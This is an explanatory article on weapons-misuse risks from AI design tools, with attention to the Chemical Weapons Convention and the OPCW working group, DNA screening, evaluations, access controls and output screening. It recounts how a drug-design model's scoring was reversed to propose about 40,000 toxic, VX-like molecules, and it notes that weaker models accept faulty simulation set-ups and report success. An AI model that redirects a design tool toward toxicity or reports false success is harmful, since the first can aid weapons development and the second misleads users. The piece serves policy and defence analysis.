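# AI tools that design physical things: misuse risks, evaluations, access controls and output screening

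## What AI design tools do and where they sit between an idea and an object

An AI design tool is software that proposes or improves the design of a physical thing, such as a drug molecule, a reactor core, a drone's airframe or a bracket. Chemists and engineers have long used computers for this work, and programs for planning chemical syntheses date back to the 1960s. Since about 2023, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots have been able to operate such software for a user who asks in ordinary words.

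Most of what people design with these tools is harmless, and much of it is valuable. But the tools could also help someone build a weapon, which makes them dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Researchers and officials disagree about what to control. Some would restrict the design tools. Others would guard the materials and laboratories needed to turn a design into an object, or leave the tools open and rely on laws against harmful conduct. Much of the disagreement is about how much a design tool contributes to making the object.

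### The design loop

Most design software runs a loop. A generator proposes candidate designs, and a predictor estimates how each would perform and scores it against the user's goal. The software keeps the high-scoring candidates, and the generator varies them to start the next round. The generator can be a neural network, a language model or a simple program that makes random changes. The predictor can be a physics simulation or a model trained on past measurements.

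Take a steel shelf bracket that weighs 200 grams. It has to carry 30 kilograms, and the designer wants a safety margin of two, so it must not break below 60. The goal is the lightest bracket that meets that limit. According to the predictor the existing bracket would break at 90 kilograms, so there is metal to spare. In the first round the generator proposes three brackets:

- 170 grams, predicted to break at 80 kilograms
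- 150 grams, predicted to break at 68 kilograms
- 130 grams, predicted to break at 52 kilograms

The software rejects the 130-gram bracket as too weak and keeps the 150-gram one, the lightest that passes. The second round starts from that bracket and moves metal from areas of low simulated stress to areas of high simulated stress, producing a 132-gram bracket with a predicted limit of 63 kilograms. A third round gets to 128 grams and 61 kilograms, and the designer stops because the gains have become too small to justify another round. The design is now 36% lighter, and nobody has made a physical bracket yet.

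The loop works on any score that someone can write down, and changing the score can be a small edit. Researchers showed this in 2022 by reversing the goal of a drug-discovery model so that it proposed toxic molecules. The score is only an estimate, so if the simulation leaves out a flaw in the steel, the real bracket may break at 50 kilograms, and the designer will find this out when they test it by hanging weights on it.

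Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, ran such a loop on a much harder part, a magnesium stent. A stent is a tube of zigzag struts that doctors expand inside a narrowed vessel to hold it open. The generator was OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which could set about 1,650 values in the stent's computer-aided design (CAD) model. The predictor was a physics simulation that took about two hours per design. The team allowed 15 simulations, including one for the original stent. GPT-6 Astra proposed up to three designs a round and read the full results before proposing more. It lowered the strain in the stent's bends, where damage begins, by 32% on the team's measure, for about US$19 in model fees. An established industrial optimiser achieved about a tenth with the same number of simulations.

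Three quarters of the gain came in the first round, when the model had seen results only for the original stent and drew largely on what it had learned in training. After that, the model depended on feedback. When the researchers shuffled the results between bends, it no longer aimed its changes at the bends under the most strain.

The stent example also shows how far a score can differ from what it is meant to measure. One of the model's earlier designs was about 25% better than the original on the score used in the design loop. In a fuller simulation, which added crimping and damage and used a different alloy, the advantage shrank to 14%. People still had to write the simulation set-up, because weaker models accept faulty set-ups and report success. They also defined which features of the stent the model could change.

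### Specialist tools, general-purpose models and agents

A specialist tool serves one field. The Molecular Transformer, for instance, predicts the outcome of chemical reactions. A general-purpose model can discuss the same reactions, write computer code and translate a letter. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) say that domain-specific models get the best results on some chemical tasks, but they expect general-purpose models to better handle the small, varied and untidy datasets that are common in chemistry.

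An agent is a general-purpose model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as design software or laboratory equipment. A user might ask it to make a bracket lighter but still safe under a 60-kilogram load. The agent breaks the request into steps, writes the CAD file, runs the simulation, reads the stresses, corrects its own errors and repeats the process. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes language models in this role as interfaces between human scientists and their software, databases and equipment. In mechanical engineering, *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) presents a system that takes a plain-language request through CAD, simulation and optimisation, which experts normally do in separate programs.

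When several programs work together, it is harder to tell which one is responsible for the result. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, distinguish specialist reaction models, language models adapted to chemistry, agents that call other software, and systems with laboratory equipment attached. They argue that if a language model calls a route-planning program and returns a way to make a molecule, the result should be attributed to the combined system. A safety test of the language model alone could therefore miss what it can do with the program attached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, identifies this gap in biology and chemistry, where most tests cover individual tools and it is unclear whether they overstate or understate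 the risk of several tools working together.

Plain-language access clearly lowers the skill needed to start a program, but how much it lowers the skill needed to get a useful result is far less certain. The same survey found little research on the question, and its contributors could not say whether plain-language access mainly helps novices or speeds up experts.

### From an idea to an object in use

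Between an idea and its use lie several steps, and design tools do much more at some of them than at others.

| Step | A shelf bracket | A new medicine | What a design tool can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone wants a lighter bracket | Someone wants a better painkiller | Suggest options; the user chooses the goal |
| Design | A CAD file | A molecular structure and a plan for making it | Much of the work |
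| Materials | Sheet steel | Starting chemicals | List what the design needs |
| Fabrication | Cutting and bending, or 3D printing | Reactions and purification | Write instructions; run some steps if it controls equipment |
| Testing | Hanging weights | Laboratory and clinical trials | Predict results and help to interpret them |
| Use | A shelf on a wall | A patient takes the drug | Little |

Designers seldom go straight from an idea to an object. After a failed test, they return to the CAD file or the molecular structure, and an otherwise good design may be ruled out because it needs a material that nobody can buy.

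For chemistry, the fullest official account of these steps comes from advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates four uses of AI: designing a molecule, planning a route to make it, predicting whether a reaction will succeed, and carrying out the synthesis with automated equipment. Only the last involves physical work. The advisers accept that planning tools can reduce the time and expertise needed to find a workable route. They also list the historical barriers to illicit production: access to precursors (the chemicals from which others are made), specialised equipment, supply chains and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down.

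Tacit knowledge is the barrier where AI's effect is hardest to judge. Alampara and colleagues point out that laboratory results can depend on conditions that nobody records, such as seasonal changes in the room, so a tool trained on published results has no data on them. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models now give some of the troubleshooting advice that a novice once had to get from an experienced colleague. The survey also cautions that AI-generated designs often don't work and need real-world testing, although testing a batch of them can still be much faster than devising candidates by hand.

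Automation is bringing design and fabrication closer together. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots perform it, and the software uses their measurements to choose the next one. Cloud laboratories, whose automated equipment customers operate remotely, could let a user go from design to product without handling any chemicals. For most people and most objects, though, someone still has to get the materials and make the thing.

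### Three kinds of safeguard

An evaluation tests what a model or tool can do, or how well its safeguards work. Testers set the model tasks and measure how well it does them, or try to get past its protections. This normally happens before anyone outside the developer starts designing with it. The results inform the decision whether to release a model, and with what protections, but the test itself doesn't block anything. In 2025 several large developers added filters to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

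An access control is a rule or technical measure that limits who may use a tool, or for what purpose. Access controls fit most naturally at the start of the design step, where a company can ask for proof of identity and a stated purpose before it opens an account. OPCW's advisers found that some vendors of chemical planning tools ask users for little or no verification, and that anyone can install some open-source tools on a private computer. Material suppliers and laboratory operators can also apply access controls at later steps.

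Output screening automatically checks a request, a design or a fabrication job for signs of danger before it goes further. This happens when a user sends a request to a model, when the finished design comes back, or when a file goes to a printer or a laboratory. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a screen wrongly stops or holds. Even a low rate can be a burden when nearly all items are harmless. If one job in 100,000 is dangerous and the false alarm rate is 1%, the screen will hold about 1,000 harmless jobs for every dangerous one that arrives, and someone has to review them all or let the customers wait.

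The advisers list possible measures for chemical design tools that closely match these safeguards: user verification, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. They took the list largely from work on biology and suggest only that it may suit chemistry.

Agents make it harder to decide where to put a safeguard. A filter on a general-purpose model checks only the requests that pass through that model, so it doesn't check those of a person who runs the specialist tool directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, in biology and chemistry, safeguards on specialist tools tend to lag behind those on general-purpose models.

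### The Chemical Weapons Convention: lists and purposes

Dual-use goods were a problem in chemistry long before AI was involved. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that nearly every country has joined, combines a general ban with lists of specific chemicals.

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A drum of toxic industrial chemical that is lawful in a plastics factory becomes a chemical weapon if its holder plans to release it in a crowd. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains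 that it applies to any chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it.

The lists, called Schedules, have the narrower purpose of identifying the chemicals subject to the treaty's verification measures, such as government declarations and inspections. The annex that contains them, reprinted in a bill before the Parliament of Canada, says they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 covers high-risk chemicals with little or no lawful use, and a WTO guide to the rules describes strict limits on their transfer between countries. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry may make in large commercial quantities, under criteria reproduced in *Annexure on Chemicals*, published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Schedule 2 lies between the two.

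Design tools put some strain on this arrangement because they can generate new molecules that may not be on any list. The ban still covers such a molecule as soon as someone intends it as a weapon. Software can quickly compare a structure with a list, but it can't look up a user's intent in the same way, so a screen based on the Schedules can enforce only part of the treaty.

### Why biology is the usual comparison

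Debates about AI and weapons often return to biology, partly because it has an unusually good checkpoint. A person who designs a gene on a computer will often order the DNA from a company that makes it to specification, and *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* identifies that order as a "key choke point", where a digital design becomes a physical one. The order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is, as IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* explains, so the company can stop a dangerous sequence before it ships. Coverage is still incomplete. Many firms screen voluntarily, which NTI, a US security non-profit, warns can leave dangerous gaps. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces the move towards binding rules in the United States and parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.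 Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target of having more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Most other fields have no single checkpoint. A chemist can buy from many suppliers whose goods have ordinary uses, and a drone builder can get motors and batteries from a hobby shop. Nuclear weapons come closest, since nobody can build one without fissile material, but the controls on that material do not screen designs before production.

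## The case for controls on the design tools

When suppliers cannot tell a dangerous purchase from an ordinary one, the design tool may be the first place anyone could notice what a customer is trying to build. People who want controls also argue that the tools supply expertise that used to take years to acquire and can propose things that are not on any control list. They add that safety work has focused on pandemics and neglected other weapons.

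### Expertise on request

Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, writes that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory skills, and that it passes on lessons that once took researchers years in a laboratory to learn. In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) sees a similar change in chemistry, where chatbots increasingly let people do without the specialised code and institutional licences that molecular design programs used to require. Jogalekar argues that AI makes an attack "marginally but consequentially more probable", and that even a few more successful attacks could badly disrupt a country, but does not predict a wave of home-made nerve agents.

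Marc-Michael Blum wrote the section on chemical weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues. He doubts that terrorists would spend scarce resources inventing a new chemical, and worries more about an AI system that guides people without expertise through using an existing one. When he wrote, in January 2025, he had no real cases from which to judge how likely this is.

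Trained chemists already benefit from the software, but it is less clear how far it can replace their training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) reports that Marwin Segler of Microsoft, speaking at an OPCW workshop in June 2022, described AI as a source of ideas for competent chemists and expected the work to go on requiring their expertise. He spoke five months before the release of ChatGPT, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

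### The 2022 demonstration

The best-known evidence for this view came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare diseases. In 2021 it was invited to a conference on advances in chemistry and biology, held every two years, that Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, helps to run. The organisers want to know whether new research could affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*). Speakers from universities and companies often consider for the first time what harm their own work could do.

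About two weeks before the meeting, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, emailed his colleague Fabio Urbina asking for examples of how someone could misuse their technology. He suggested seeing how quickly it could design something like VX, a nerve agent that governments developed as a weapon in the 20th century. The email appears in the slides of *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024).

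The company's commercial system, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally penalizes any that it predicts to be toxic. Ekins and Urbina changed it to favor toxic molecules instead, much as a designer could set the bracket software to find the bracket that breaks soonest. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules above the toxicity threshold they had set. These included VX and other known nerve agents. Many of the others were new, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be more toxic than VX.

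Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the team did not investigate whether a chemist could make the new molecules. Ekins writes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a reply to critics, that finding VX was enough to validate the method and that they stopped there. The company has never shared the molecules, despite emailed requests for them.

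Ekins and Urbina wrote *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* with two arms control specialists, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the commentary in March 2022. According to later slides by Ekins, Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, and the editors and reviewers then cut further details. Within months Ekins had briefed the White House, the OPCW and the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological goods.

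*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, notes that the team showed that someone can easily redirect a drug-design tool and that the redirected search produces a great many candidates, but did not show that the candidates are poisonous. The exercise is also not good evidence about novices, because the people who redirected the tool had built it. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the work felt no different from what the company had done before.

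### What the critics said

Most critics accepted the result but doubted that it brought anyone much closer to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help produce a weapon. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Kosal points out that someone still has to make the chemical and handle it safely. This is difficult with known agents and harder with a new one, because nobody has studied its properties.

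Connor Coley, who develops molecular design software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the 2022 OPCW workshop that the concern was obvious but "should not be overblown". Saeed and colleagues report that he listed practical decisions that the software of the time left to the chemist, including the choice of flask.

Other critics asked why anyone would want a new nerve agent. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that the existing ones are lethal enough, and also thought that anyone in the field already knew that a toxicity model could run in reverse. Brackmann and colleagues, writing for the conference that had prompted the work, called it a wake-up call but agreed that established agents would be easier to make. Vijay Pande, who runs a large life-sciences investment fund, went further, saying it is so easy for a molecule to be toxic that an AI system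 designing toxic ones was neither new nor frightening.

Blum calls Pande's argument misleading. A chemical weapon must be exceptionally toxic and have physical properties that make it usable, and Cold War states stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities. Designing an effective weapon may therefore be as hard as designing an effective drug. This answers Pande well, but it also makes the 40,000 molecules less alarming, because a weapons programme would probably have to discard nearly all of its early candidates, as drug companies do.

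Critics asked what the exercise was worth if nobody made the molecules. Ekins replied that the drug industry is under pressure to make and test what its software proposes, and that some companies may have no ethical check to stop them. The team also argued that making the molecules was easier than it looked. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* quotes the team as saying that many companies make molecules to order and that the business is poorly regulated. But if the team is right about that, checks on those companies might do more good than checks on the software.

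The critics have the stronger argument about new molecules where terrorists are concerned, but it applies less well to states. Blum warns that a government could run a weapons programme behind a shell company that appears to be using AI to develop drugs, or buy a struggling start-up for its technology. Such a government would have the chemists and laboratories that a terrorist group lacks.

### Designs that no list names

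Jogalekar gives the fullest version of the argument about lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules describe chemicals by their structure, while design software can search for a biological effect. If a supplier checked every order against a list of 300 structures, a molecule with the same effect as a listed one but a different structure would pass. Countries also update the Schedules slowly, by consensus. They took 27 months to add the Novichok nerve agents after the first known attack with one.

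The Novichok case shows that the problem is older than AI. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* describes the Schedules as too rigid for new kinds of substance. Human chemists made the substances it uses as examples, which include synthetic street drugs and Novichok agents. AI could make such cases more common.

However, the 2022 demonstration is a poor example of the problem. Ekins, whose company holds the 40,000 molecules, says in slides that the Convention's Schedules cover all of them under an entry for precursors, although Jogalekar is confident that some would not appear on any current list. The Schedules can cover molecules they do not name because some entries cover whole families of related structures. Even a molecule outside every family would be illegal as a weapon under the general purpose criterion. The gap is practical, because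 a supplier or customs officer can check an order against a list but cannot check a buyer's intentions in the same way.

Jogalekar proposes listing chemicals by what they do. The OPCW would use AI to predict which molecules could act like known weapons, and would investigate any compound that acted strongly enough on the protein that nerve agents attack. Some Alzheimer's drugs act on that protein too, so the rule would also catch legitimate medical research. It would also rely on a kind of toxicity prediction that critics of the 2022 work questioned as unreliable. Publishing the list of predicted weapons would give everyone the sort of information that Ekins's team withheld.

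### Why a pandemic test is not enough

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue centrally that a developer that tests a model only for help with pandemics learns little about its usefulness for other weapons. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, published in *Time* in February 2026, they say the safety field is preoccupied with a lone terrorist with a virus and has paid too little attention to states and organised groups. Making a chemical weapon or an improvised explosive involves different technical steps from making a virus that spreads, so a model that gives poor advice on growing a virus might still give good advice on industrial chemistry. They therefore want separate tests for each type of weapon.

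Some AI companies, they write, publish the results of pandemic tests without saying whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. Blum had made a similar complaint a year earlier. The tests OpenAI published for its o1 model in September 2024 covered only biology among the CBRN weapons, because OpenAI considered biology the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. Blum called this "highly debateable and probably wrong", noting that attackers have used chemical weapons more often than any other weapon of mass destruction in recent years. Most academic work on dual-use research over the past two decades has likewise concerned biology or advanced AI, according to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*.

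A developer with only a few qualified testers might reasonably start with pandemics, which could kill the most people. A virus can spread around the world from one release, while a chemical attack harms people nearby. Hersman and Nelson accept that the other threats are smaller, but they consider them more probable and still capable of killing many people. They also suggest that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a system that monitors only for pandemic threats would miss the early warning. The essay gives no example of this, and it does not compare one model's scores across different weapons, which would be the most direct way to show how much a pandemic test misses.

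Hersman and Nelson propose a partnership between governments and companies. Governments have classified intelligence about which states and groups are seeking weapons, and how. Companies understand their models and can see when a user behaves suspiciously. Neither can give the other everything it knows, so the partnership would use joint teams whose members have clearance to see both kinds of information. Such a team could tell a company which questions to test without publishing them, and could recognise a pattern in user activity that the company's own staff would overlook. Hersman and Nelson do not settle who would run the teams or what customer data the teams could see.

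### From molecules to reactors, drones and parts

The argument could extend beyond chemistry, because any tool that runs a design loop can work towards a harmful goal. Hersman and Nelson already include explosives. For other objects, the comparison with molecules only partly holds.

Nuclear engineering requires scarce expertise, and an agent that could set up and interpret reactor simulations would save a small team a lot of work. But even an excellent reactor design needs uranium to run, and control lists already cover nuclear materials and specialised equipment. A new design would still need items on those lists, so the argument that control lists miss new designs is weak here. Verifying users is more promising than in chemistry, because reactor design has relatively few legitimate customers and most are easy to identify. The main worry would be a government that already has engineers and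 wants to work in secret. According to Blum, debate about AI in the nuclear field has mostly concerned the command and control of existing weapons.

**Drones.** A design tool can produce a dangerous drone without anyone reversing its goal, because a drone designed to carry a two-kilogram parcel for 20 kilometres can also carry a harmful payload of the same weight. Screening the finished design would not distinguish the two uses, because the airframe, motors and battery would be the same. Someone who wants a drone can also buy one ready-made, which reduces the value of design help. Reinhold and colleagues raise concerns about AI in cheap consumer drones, but these are about the navigation and image-recognition software that flies a finished drone.

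**Machine parts.** The argument about expertise is strongest here, as GPT-6 Astra's work on the stent suggests, although the model still needed people to set up the simulation. The argument about lists is harder to apply, because many parts have no obvious purpose until someone fits them to something else. Past predictions about 3D printing are also a reason for some caution. Brackmann and colleagues recall early fears that it would let people get round export controls by printing equipment for making chemical or biological weapons. By 2022 the technology had not developed as feared.

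The case for controls on design tools is strongest for molecules, because toxicity is a property of the molecule itself. A drone's danger depends mostly on what it carries and where someone flies it, and a design tool may have no information about either.

### What supporters ask for

Supporters of controls want developers to test tools before release, verify users, keep logs and screen outputs. *Foundations of Evil*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that the safest course is to evaluate every new model and restrict the dangerous ones. It acknowledges that this might do little about threats nobody had identified when the developer built the model. Blum asks for public funding to develop reproducible ways of rating the risks. He wants this work done quickly, because the results of a three-year project would be out of date by the time anyone acted on them.

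Ekins and his co-authors proposed putting applicants on a waiting list while the company checks their credentials, before giving them models, data or code that they could easily misuse. They also proposed access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to software the company controls. Ekins told Scientific American that a company could then limit how many molecules each user generates, or return only molecules with low predicted toxicity. The ten recommendations in Ekins's slides also include ethics training, keeping a person involved in the design process and disclosing possible misuse in publications.

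Export controls could apply the same idea across borders. When Blum reviewed the Australia Group's lists, they covered only a few kinds of software and did not mention AI. He suggests adding AI systems that are particularly relevant to developing new chemical agents or dispersing them. But he thinks the European Union should draft any wider regulation now and wait to impose it, because rules imposed before the risks are clear might fail to address them and hold back useful work.

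Jogalekar warns that a series of harmless-looking questions can add up to dangerous knowledge. A company could notice this only if it logged the whole series. Customers have good reasons to object to logging, because a drug company's unreleased molecules are among its most valuable secrets. Jogalekar expects intellectual property restrictions to prevent vendors from seeing how customers use their software.

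Output screening has trouble telling whether a user intends harm. Blum gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for an efficient way to spray pesticide. The person could be a farmer or a terrorist, and the answer would look the same. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes intervening earlier, by censoring sensitive data before a model can learn from it.

All these measures burden legitimate users, who are the great majority. von Csefalvay predicts that they would slow research without stopping a determined adversary. In later slides, Ekins asks whether the 2022 work should have happened at all, and whether politicians might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science. One company's restrictions may also achieve little, because Ekins's team used widely available data and software, and a competent chemist whom the company turned away could build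 something similar.

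## The case for guarding materials, equipment and laboratories

People who would rather guard materials, equipment and laboratories argue that a dangerous design does little harm by itself. Most people who had one could not get the materials, would lack the skill to use them, or would give up when the first tests failed. Someone who is refused design software by a company may be able to download something similar the same day, but they can't get uranium or ten years of laboratory experience that way. Physical controls also work whether the design came from an AI tool, a textbook or a human expert.

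### What past weapons programmes lacked

A design file contains explicit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* defines as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". It leaves out tacit knowledge, which is practical skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this skill matters so much that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to redevelop much of the skill.

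The physicists who built the first atomic bomb expected the difficulty to lie in producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

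Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s exercise in which the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They came up with a credible design on paper, but they did not have to produce any material or build anything.

Countries that had a bomb design to copy still had to learn how to build it. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, describes how the Soviet Union received documents on the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years to build its own. That was slightly longer than the original project, though the Soviets spent part of the time creating a nuclear industry. Pakistan is a better test of how much skill matters. According to press reports that Dennis treats with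 some caution, China gave it a bomb design in 1982 along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons. This help seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

The United States had similar trouble when it opened Livermore as its second weapons laboratory in 1952. The designers there had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so inexperience may not fully explain the failures. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers.

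Skilled people must also be able to work together. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet biological weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Some described colleagues who faked results to avoid punishment, according to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015). Secrecy rules stopped many scientists from passing on their skills, even within one institute. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that the secrecy a covert programme needs conflicts with the open exchange that produces knowledge. A terrorist cell would face the same conflict with far fewer people.

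These histories are better evidence of delay than of prevention. Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond. Nearly all the examples are states, and several eventually succeeded.

The evidence also comes from nuclear and biological weapons, and chemical weapons need less specialised industry than nuclear ones. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with a nerve agent. The case fits the argument about skill, because the cult had trained chemists and its own production plant, which few terrorist groups have, but controls on materials also failed.

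### Checks on materials and customers

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main international check on chemicals. Governments declare sites that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to verify the declarations. This is a strong check on large plants, which are hard to hide and keep detailed records, but a weaker one on quantities below the declaration limits and chemicals that are not on the lists. OPCW's advisers on AI write that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. They recommend that OPCW itself use AI planning software to look for gaps in the lists. A government can also join the treaty and then break it. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

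Each country is responsible for protecting its own chemical sites from theft. In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk sites to keep security plans and check staff against a terrorist watch list. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, which left the government unable to enforce those plans.

Suppliers' checks on customers are most developed for exports. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, explain that the 43 participants in the Australia Group require licences for listed chemicals and equipment. Catch-all controls can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities have told it, that the item might be meant for a chemical or biological weapons programme. These controls partly make up for gaps in the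 lists, but only if someone already suspects the buyer.

Large, established companies generally know the export licensing rules well, but start-ups often have few staff and may have no one responsible for compliance. The rules also don't apply when the buyer and seller are in the same country. The only check may then be a sales clerk who wonders why a new customer wants a product. Each supplier also sees only its own orders.

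Nuclear material has the strongest checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies technical measures, called safeguards, to provide reassurance that the material stays in peaceful use, as an IAEA official explained to the OPCW's advisers in 2025 (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group*, 2025). States report what they hold, and inspectors verify the reports with measurements, seals and cameras. Inspectors can notice missing material without having to guess what anyone intends to do with it.

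However, safeguards depend on governments letting inspectors in. North Korea expelled them in 2009. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors cover only some of their facilities. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. These failures all involve states, whereas a private group would have to steal or buy material that its owners count and guard, so a nuclear design adds little to what such a group can do.

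Contract manufacturers, which make chemicals or parts to order, are better placed than raw material suppliers to notice a dangerous design because customers have to send them the design. But customer review is patchy. A company that makes a listed chemical must follow the national rules that implement the Convention, and one that ships abroad must follow export rules. Beyond that, companies can often choose whether to ask what an order is for.

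Review would probably work better for molecules than for machine parts. A chemist at the company can look up what similar molecules do, but a machinist with a drawing of a valve may not know where the customer will fit it. Even in the DNA trade, many providers have no explicit duty to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026).

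### How automation could wear down the skill barrier

The main objection is that people can build skills into machines. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only in laboratories with an unusually gifted technician. Manufacturers later standardised it, and a laboratory can now buy a PCR machine and train someone to use it. This happened without modern AI. If AI speeds up this process and extends it to more kinds of laboratory work, past weapons programmes will be a poorer guide to future ones.

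The American company On Demand Pharmaceuticals, for example, makes software that guides workers, including non-experts, through making and preparing medicines one step at a time. It is also developing cameras that check whether a worker has picked up the right material and performed the right action. In a six-month pilot, the company delivered about 12,000 doses of seven drugs. The OPCW's advisers discussed the system in September 2025 and noted that it made synthesis more approachable, but that the original design and formulation still took expertise. The company's experts had done the difficult thinking in advance, and its suppliers and staff had put together kits of measured ingredients. Someone trying to make an unfamiliar chemical would have neither the experts' preparation nor the kits.

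Cloud laboratories remove more of the manual work. A chemist at a paint company who wants to know which of 40 mixtures fades least could open an account, describe the experiment in the laboratory's software and post the samples. Robots would run the tests while the chemist watched the data arrive and adjusted the instructions. The laboratory would then send a report and, in some cases, return the products. In a self-driving laboratory, the chemist would only set the goal, and the software would choose which mixtures to test.

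Cloud laboratories have operated commercially for over a decade. Transcriptic, a Silicon Valley company that started in 2012, called itself the first robotic cloud laboratory for the life sciences. Its enclosed robotic units were each about the size of a parking space and held around 20 devices (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). The industry is still small. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations in 2025, and *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues against much higher estimates.

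Brockmann and colleagues concluded that such a laboratory could help a weapons programme with development and early testing, and that a state with a small research team might gain a good deal. But they thought it highly unlikely that anyone could produce military quantities in one without detection. Customers still needed laboratory experience to set a sensible goal and foresee where an experiment might fail. Remote data could not fully replace a person watching the experiment, and robots could not yet do some of the necessary tasks.

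These limits apply to the equipment of early 2025, and several are engineering problems that companies are trying to solve for ordinary customers. The limit on quantity will probably last longer, because a large order of a toxic chemical is conspicuous even if no human handles it.

### The OPCW working group's report

The OPCW's director-general announced a working group on AI in July 2024. The group had a one-year mandate, covering 2025, to study how AI affects the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the risks and opportunities it creates for carrying out the treaty. The 15 members came from the organisation's scientific advisory board, universities and industry. They met in The Hague and Shanghai, heard 26 presentations and published their report in March 2026.

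The group found that some companies now sell access to synthesis-planning software over the internet, others install it on a customer's own computers, and some build it into automated laboratories. Some commercial services are "black boxes", where a user submits a molecule or a goal and gets an answer without seeing how the software reached it. The group also described agents that can pursue a broad goal for long periods and try several approaches at once, with little human guidance.

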